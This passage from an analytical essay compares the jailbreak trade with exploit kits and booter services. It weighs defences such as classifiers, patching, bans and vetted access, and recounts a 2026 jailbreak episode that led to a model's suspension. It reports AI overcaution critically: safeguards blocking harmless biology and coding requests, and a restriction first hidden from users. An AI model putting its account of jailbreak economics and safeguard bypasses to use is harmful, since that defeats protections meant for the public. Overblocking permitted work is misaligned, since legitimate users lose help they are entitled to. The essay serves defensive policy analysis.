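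Sellers often repackaged exploits too. The 89 exploits on RuMarket attacked only 57 different flaws, and when sellers reused an exploit in another package, they usually did so within about six months. A wrapper service that gives an existing model and a public jailbreak a new name does much the same thing, so counting the products on sale overstates innovation in both markets.

Kit authors also served customers at very different levels, as the difference between Blackhole and Cool shows. Criminal chatbots also sell at a range of prices, but it is much less clear that an expensive one comes with a better jailbreak.

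### Where it breaks down

The most important difference is that a kit author could still make a living from old flaws after a patch, which a seller of jailbreaks for hosted models can't do. Even the exploits that were new to the market when they appeared in kits on RuMarket attacked flaws that had typically been public for 294 days. Some appeared much faster, and iTnews' *#BlackHat* (2012) reported astonishment at how quickly new flaws reached Blackhole.

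Suppose an exploit and a jailbreak both work on every target for three weeks before a patch comes out. The jailbreak then stops working. The exploit continues to work on computers without the patch, and their number halves every six months. Over its remaining life, it would provide as much use as another 8.7 months at full strength, because

$$\int_0^\infty 2^{-t/6}\,dt = \frac{6}{\ln 2} \approx 8.7$$

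with $t$ in months. That gives the exploit more than 13 times the jailbreak's total use. If each sold at the same price per use, an exploit author could therefore spend over 13 times as much on finding one. The advantage is smaller when a provider blocks only the wording of a jailbreak and a seller can repair it cheaply.

Exploit kits were also harder to monitor than wrappers around hosted models. Defenders had to search the internet for attack sites, whereas a wrapper sends its customers' requests straight to the company that could shut it down.

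Open-weight models, which no provider can patch, are the closest equivalent jailbreakers have to computers without updates, but the similarity is limited. Exploit kits became more valuable when there were more outdated computers, because criminals could rob the owners. An open model is only a tool, and the spread of more and better open models mostly makes jailbreaks for hosted models less valuable.

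An exploit kit also gave its customer control of a victim's computer, with the passwords and files on it, and the customer could rob the owner or sell the access within minutes. A jailbreak usually produces text or code, which the customer still has to use on somebody. Exceptions include fake nude images, which do harm as soon as somebody shares them, and agents that break into a company's network, which give the customer something much closer to what a kit provided.

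### What the comparison predicts

If jailbreaking follows the history of exploit kits where the two are alike, basic access should keep getting cheaper, while jailbreaks for the best-defended models become scarcer and more expensive. Customers will probably stay with sellers who can replace jailbreaks and accounts quickly, whatever the product is called. The arrest of a leading seller should disrupt customers for some months and then give a competitor the chance to replace that seller.

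The differences also suggest that, against a provider that patches quickly, no single jailbreak is likely to support a large business for a year as old exploits did for kit authors. Sellers are likely to move to weakly guarded or open models instead. Crime is likely to increase most where the model's output is nearly the finished product, and least where offenders still need scarce accomplices or have to get past a bank's checks.

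This view would be weaker if a service kept the same jailbreak working on a well-defended model for many months while serving thousands of paying customers. That would show that central patching matters much less than the comparison assumes. A lasting fall in sales across the market after one arrest, with no change in the models or their safeguards, would also count against this view, because it would suggest that the trade depends on a few irreplaceable people.

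The most worrying finding would be that many novices make a steady income from fraud or extortion using cheap jailbroken chatbots, without buying other services or working with experienced criminals. There was never evidence that buying an exploit kit alone was enough to do this. If a jailbreak alone were enough, the difficulty of the later steps would no longer be protecting victims, and the history of exploit kits would be falsely reassuring.

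## Which defences change the incentives, and who bears their cost?

Most defences against jailbreaking raise only one part of an offender's costs. In the earlier cost model, each use of a jailbreak costs $F/N + a/k + h/p$, where the terms are the costs of discovery, replacement accounts and attempts respectively. Each defence usually costs other people something too.

| Measure | What it raises for offenders | Whom it hinders most | Who else pays |
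|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger classifiers | Discovery cost and failed attempts | People with little skill or time | Users whose harmless requests look risky |
| Fast patches | Discovery cost per use | Finders who keep a jailbreak private, and sellers who promise repairs | Users of whatever the patch blocks by mistake |
| Account bans and monitoring | Number of accounts needed | People who share a jailbreak widely | Wrongly banned users, and customers who need confidentiality |
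| Identity checks | Price of each account | Offenders without stolen accounts | Every honest user who has to pass the check |
| Lawsuits and arrests | Sellers' legal risk | Sellers whom investigators can name | Taxpayers and the companies that sue |
| Closing forums | Time spent looking for a jailbreak | Novices | Members who did nothing harmful |

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin". A minor jailbreak is not enough to get through this margin, so an offender needs a better one, which takes more work to find.

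This buffer burdens people doing legitimate work in the same field. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it released Fable 5. By August it had cut these blocks by about 85%, mainly on everyday health and educational questions, but Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic says that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That is a fair defence for most users, but it left professional biologists without the capabilities they needed so that others could use the model sooner.

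Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on a test of agentic coding, which means Fable completed about 8% fewer tasks. The developer paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This is one comparison on one test, and some of the gap could be chance.

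Blocking harmless requests can also lead legitimate users to jailbreak a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 requests about computer security is malicious, and that a classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 990 malicious ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. If 2% of the harmless blocks led someone to look for a jailbreak, there would be about 1,000 such searches, as many as there were malicious requests, and the provider's investigators would have to tell the two groups apart. Nobody seems to have measured how often wrongly blocked users go on to jailbreak a model.

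Anthropic reduces this incentive by sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Suppose an answer from Fable is worth $10 to a programmer and an answer from the weaker model is worth $9. A jailbreak that costs $1.27 per use isn't worthwhile, because it gets the programmer only $1 more in value. If the request were refused, the programmer would have to do the work by hand, for a result worth only $4 after the extra time. The jailbreak would then add $6 in value and be worth its cost. The same design limits what offenders get. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker model.

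Users need to know when a safeguard limits a model's help. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users, then apologised and made the restriction visible. A hidden safeguard is harder to get around because an offender can't easily tell whether an attempt has worked, but an honest user may also rely on a worse answer without knowing it.

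In September Anthropic said that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions from the new cyber safeguards. It also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but only part of the fall came from a more accurate classifier. Part came from a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had previously tried to restrict.

### Patches, bans and identity checks

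The best evidence that patching hinders novices is still the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, in which members complained that a jailbreak rarely lasted more than a week. But patches can also cause false alarms, as Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 did. Anthropic now promises to start preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Faster patching leaves less time to test fixes on harmless requests, so it will probably cause more false alarms, at least at first.

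There is less evidence that account bans deter anyone with money. Anthropic says that companies copying its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Most of these companies aren't jailbreaking the models to commit crimes, but they show that a well-funded group can treat accounts as disposable.

To decide whom to ban, a provider also needs records of what people asked. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 and acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this "carries real costs for us with customers". The company has since developed a system that lets businesses keep the records in their own cloud storage.

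Bans and identity checks work much better together than separately. In the earlier example, accounts cost $4 and lasted for 20 uses, and each use cost $1.27 in total. If identity checks added $50 to the price of an account, each use would cost $3.77. If the provider instead banned each account after two uses, each use would cost $3.07. With both measures, each use would cost $28.07. Stolen accounts weaken this combination because the real owner has already passed the check. The checks would also take honest users more than 800,000 hours in total if 10 million of them each spent five minutes proving who they were.

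### Does vetted access remove the reason to jailbreak?

Providers can check only the people who want looser safeguards, instead of everyone. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security work, which have included Mythos models since October.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
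| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for Red Team Access need evidence such as professional certificates or a record of past tests. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level with the US government.

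For a professional who qualifies, waiting two days probably takes less effort than searching for a jailbreak, and carries no risk of a ban. Demand suggests that many people prefer the official route. AppSec Santa (2026), a practitioner's site, could name only three companies in the first group in May, but by October so many organisations were applying for Red Team Access that reviews were running late. Organisations had also spent two months lobbying for an earlier version of Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI has a similar system. Lobbying also costs money, which favours organisations that can afford it.

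None of this shows that vetted access reduces jailbreaking, since the applicants might never have tried to jailbreak a model. Anthropic could test this by comparing how often people attempted jailbreaks before and after approval, or by comparing approved users with similar people still waiting, but there seem to be no published results.

The scheme leaves some people with a reason to jailbreak. In July Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. At first, Mythos 5.1 went only to a set of US organisations. Individuals can get only the lowest level, and a hobbyist who values anonymity won't want to send a passport photo.

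Looser safeguards also depend on approved users behaving well. The practitioner's post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* describes getting approval within a few days and then finding that Claude would write ransomware, which the approval had explicitly excluded. This is a single account from the spring, before Anthropic introduced the current levels. If it is accurate, a thief could gain a lot from stealing an approved user's login. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

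### Do takedowns last?

No comparable study measures what happens after police close a criminal chatbot. The closest evidence comes from "booters", websites that customers pay to knock someone else's site or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Unlimited use costs about $20 a month. Like wrapper services, booters sell a technical attack by subscription to people who couldn't carry it out themselves.

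In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. A second wave of seizures, covering 13 domains, followed in May 2023. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) hosted a warning page and used it to count people who tried to visit the seized sites. They also compared four sets of data on attacks and read what users and operators were posting.

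Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned. The rest came back, typically within a day, but their new sites had 80% to 90% less traffic than the old ones. Worldwide attacks fell by 20% to 40% but recovered within about six weeks, so the first wave prevented at most about two and a half weeks' worth of normal attacks. All the booters in the second wave returned, typically within two days, and attacks hardly changed.

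Even the six-week effect may be partly seasonal. In two of the four datasets, Vu and colleagues' model shows a fall around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, about as large as the one a year later. They acknowledge that their estimate is an upper bound.

Arrests reduced attacks by booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, for about two weeks, and court sentences had no widespread effect, according to Glasgow City of Science and Innovation's summary of *Booting the booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues. The cheapest success was a British police campaign, costing a few thousand pounds, that showed warnings to people who searched for booters. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped, and similar campaigns in other countries had mixed results.

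Collier and colleagues also list the closure of the booter section on Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, among the interventions that worked. But customers then scattered across Discord and Telegram channels, much as jailbreakers reportedly did after Reddit's ban. In 2017 PayPal closed booters' accounts, which reduced their revenue until they switched to cryptocurrency, which sellers of jailbroken chatbots already accept.

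Seizing a chatbot's website would therefore probably disrupt the trade for weeks rather than years, though it might discourage casual customers. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), by the same researchers, argues that it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of easy tools for teenagers. Wrapper services should be easier to interrupt than most booters because the company whose model they use can cut them off without a court order, though the operator may then open another account.

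### Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It had told the government the release date several times and the government hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Pliny soon claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic replied that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general, public information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic argued that a real jailbreak would have to get past its separate classifiers and give meaningful help with something dangerous.

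On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, without providing details of the threat.

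The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. CNAS says this was the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other companies to consider whether they needed ways to check nationality, so one jailbreak report could lead to identity checks across the industry.

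On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained the new classifier, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks.

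### Was it a serious jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had got past the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted one. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". In a Politico report that IAPP summarises, another official called the controls a last resort after hours of begging. The government's concern was reasonable because Fable 5 was safe to release only with that barrier in place, so a breach could matter even if the first thing to get through was harmless.

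Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that publicly available models could find the same flaws. On the day of the order, it described the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic then tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5.

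Katie Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's request and seems to be the only outside expert who has. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, made ordinary defensive requests, and needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing repairs. She denied that this bypassed the safeguards. She also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders.

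Anthropic wasn't paying Moussouris, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, but it chose her, and she had previously helped negotiate exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. Kahn (2026) reports that consulting her may have made the dispute worse, because the administration regarded her as a political opponent. An assessor both sides trusted would have been more useful.

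Based on the public evidence, the technique gave attackers little or nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. That conclusion relies heavily on Anthropic's own tests, and nobody has described what the other five companies told officials. Moussouris was half right about the fix, since Anthropic blocked the technique but also interfered with routine coding work. Less than three months after the order, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, though it still blocks exploit development.

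### Higher stakes for reporting and publishing

Before June 2026, someone who published a jailbreak could expect the provider to patch it. Now they also have to consider that the government might withdraw the model. If ten million users had each valued Fable 5 at 10 cents a day more than the next-best model, 19 days without it would have cost them $19 million, more than 500 times Anthropic's top bounty. Pliny's caution in July 2026 suggests some people who find jailbreaks consider such losses.

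The episode may also have made private reporting less attractive. A researcher who tells the government about a minor flaw can't be sure that officials will treat it as minor, and a competitor might see an advantage in exaggerating it. There is no evidence that this happened with Fable 5, and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had a financial reason not to harm the company. But a rule that punishes a provider for any reported jailbreak would reward hostile reports, and might let someone extort money from the provider by threatening to publish.

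Providers now have a stronger reason to block too much, since annoying customers hurts them far less than a shutdown. They also have more reason to cooperate with officials before a release. One person familiar with the episode told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". But a source familiar with the government's thinking said that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. If other companies believe that, they will respond to reports faster.

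### Two severity scales

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks, and CNAS has suggested a different set of measures.

| What it measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much the jailbreak adds to what offenders could already do | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
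| Whether it works for one reply, a conversation or a long agent task | No separate score | Depth |
| How little effort and skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | No separate score |
| How easily other people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4 and intends each level to be several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, assessors can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak had produced a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

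Anthropic's scale would not have settled the argument about Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain from the technique was zero, so scoring would have stopped there. Officials who believed that the technique gave access to Mythos would have started with a high score and raised it because the technique was easy to use. CNAS also proposes that US government agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before choosing a response, from a patch to a shutdown. That would have helped more than a score, because the two sides disagreed about what capability the technique gave, which could be tested.

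### Should a secret jailbreak score lower?

Both proposals treat a jailbreak as worse if more people can get it. This is clearly right for a given jailbreak at a given moment, because making it public lets everyone use it, including those who already could.

Over time the answer is less clear, because a public jailbreak usually gets patched sooner. Suppose one lasts 21 days if public and 240 if secret, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that 10,000 novices each use the public one to do $10 of damage a day, or $2.1 million over the 21 days. A capable group can use the jailbreak either way, but secrecy gives the group another 219 days. The secret jailbreak does more total harm if the group causes more than about $9,600 of damage a day, which an intelligence service or a large ransomware gang could easily exceed.

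The rule can also mislead assessors when they compare different jailbreaks. If each of Anthropic's four scores ran from 0 to 4, a secret jailbreak that scored 0 for discoverability and 4 for everything else would total 12. A public jailbreak that scored 4 for discoverability and ease of use, but only 2 each for capability gain and breadth, would also total 12. A state-backed group would much prefer the first and could afford to look for it. Anthropic's severity scale covers only cybersecurity, but the company does worry about such groups and cites state weapons programmes as a reason for Fable 5's strict biology safeguards.

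Anthropic gives a discoverability score of zero both to a jailbreak that a trusted researcher has reported and kept confidential and to one that takes months of specialist work to find, even though the risks differ. The reported jailbreak is low-risk while nobody else has found it. The hard-to-find one may be out of reach for a novice, but a government may be able to afford the work, and the provider may never learn that the government has it.

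Providers still have good reasons to prioritize public jailbreaks. Many more people can use them immediately, and a provider can only score jailbreaks it knows about. Capable groups may also have less need of a jailbreak. Anthropic's assessors can raise a score that looks too low, but only if they notice the problem each time.

A better rule would be to score each jailbreak separately for the harm that many unskilled people could do with it and the harm that a single well-funded group could do, then base the response on the higher score. A cheap public jailbreak for writing scam messages would score highly on the first, and an expensive secret one that let an agent break into well-defended networks would score highly on the second. When a jailbreak is reported confidentially, assessors would also need to estimate how likely it is that someone else has already found it.
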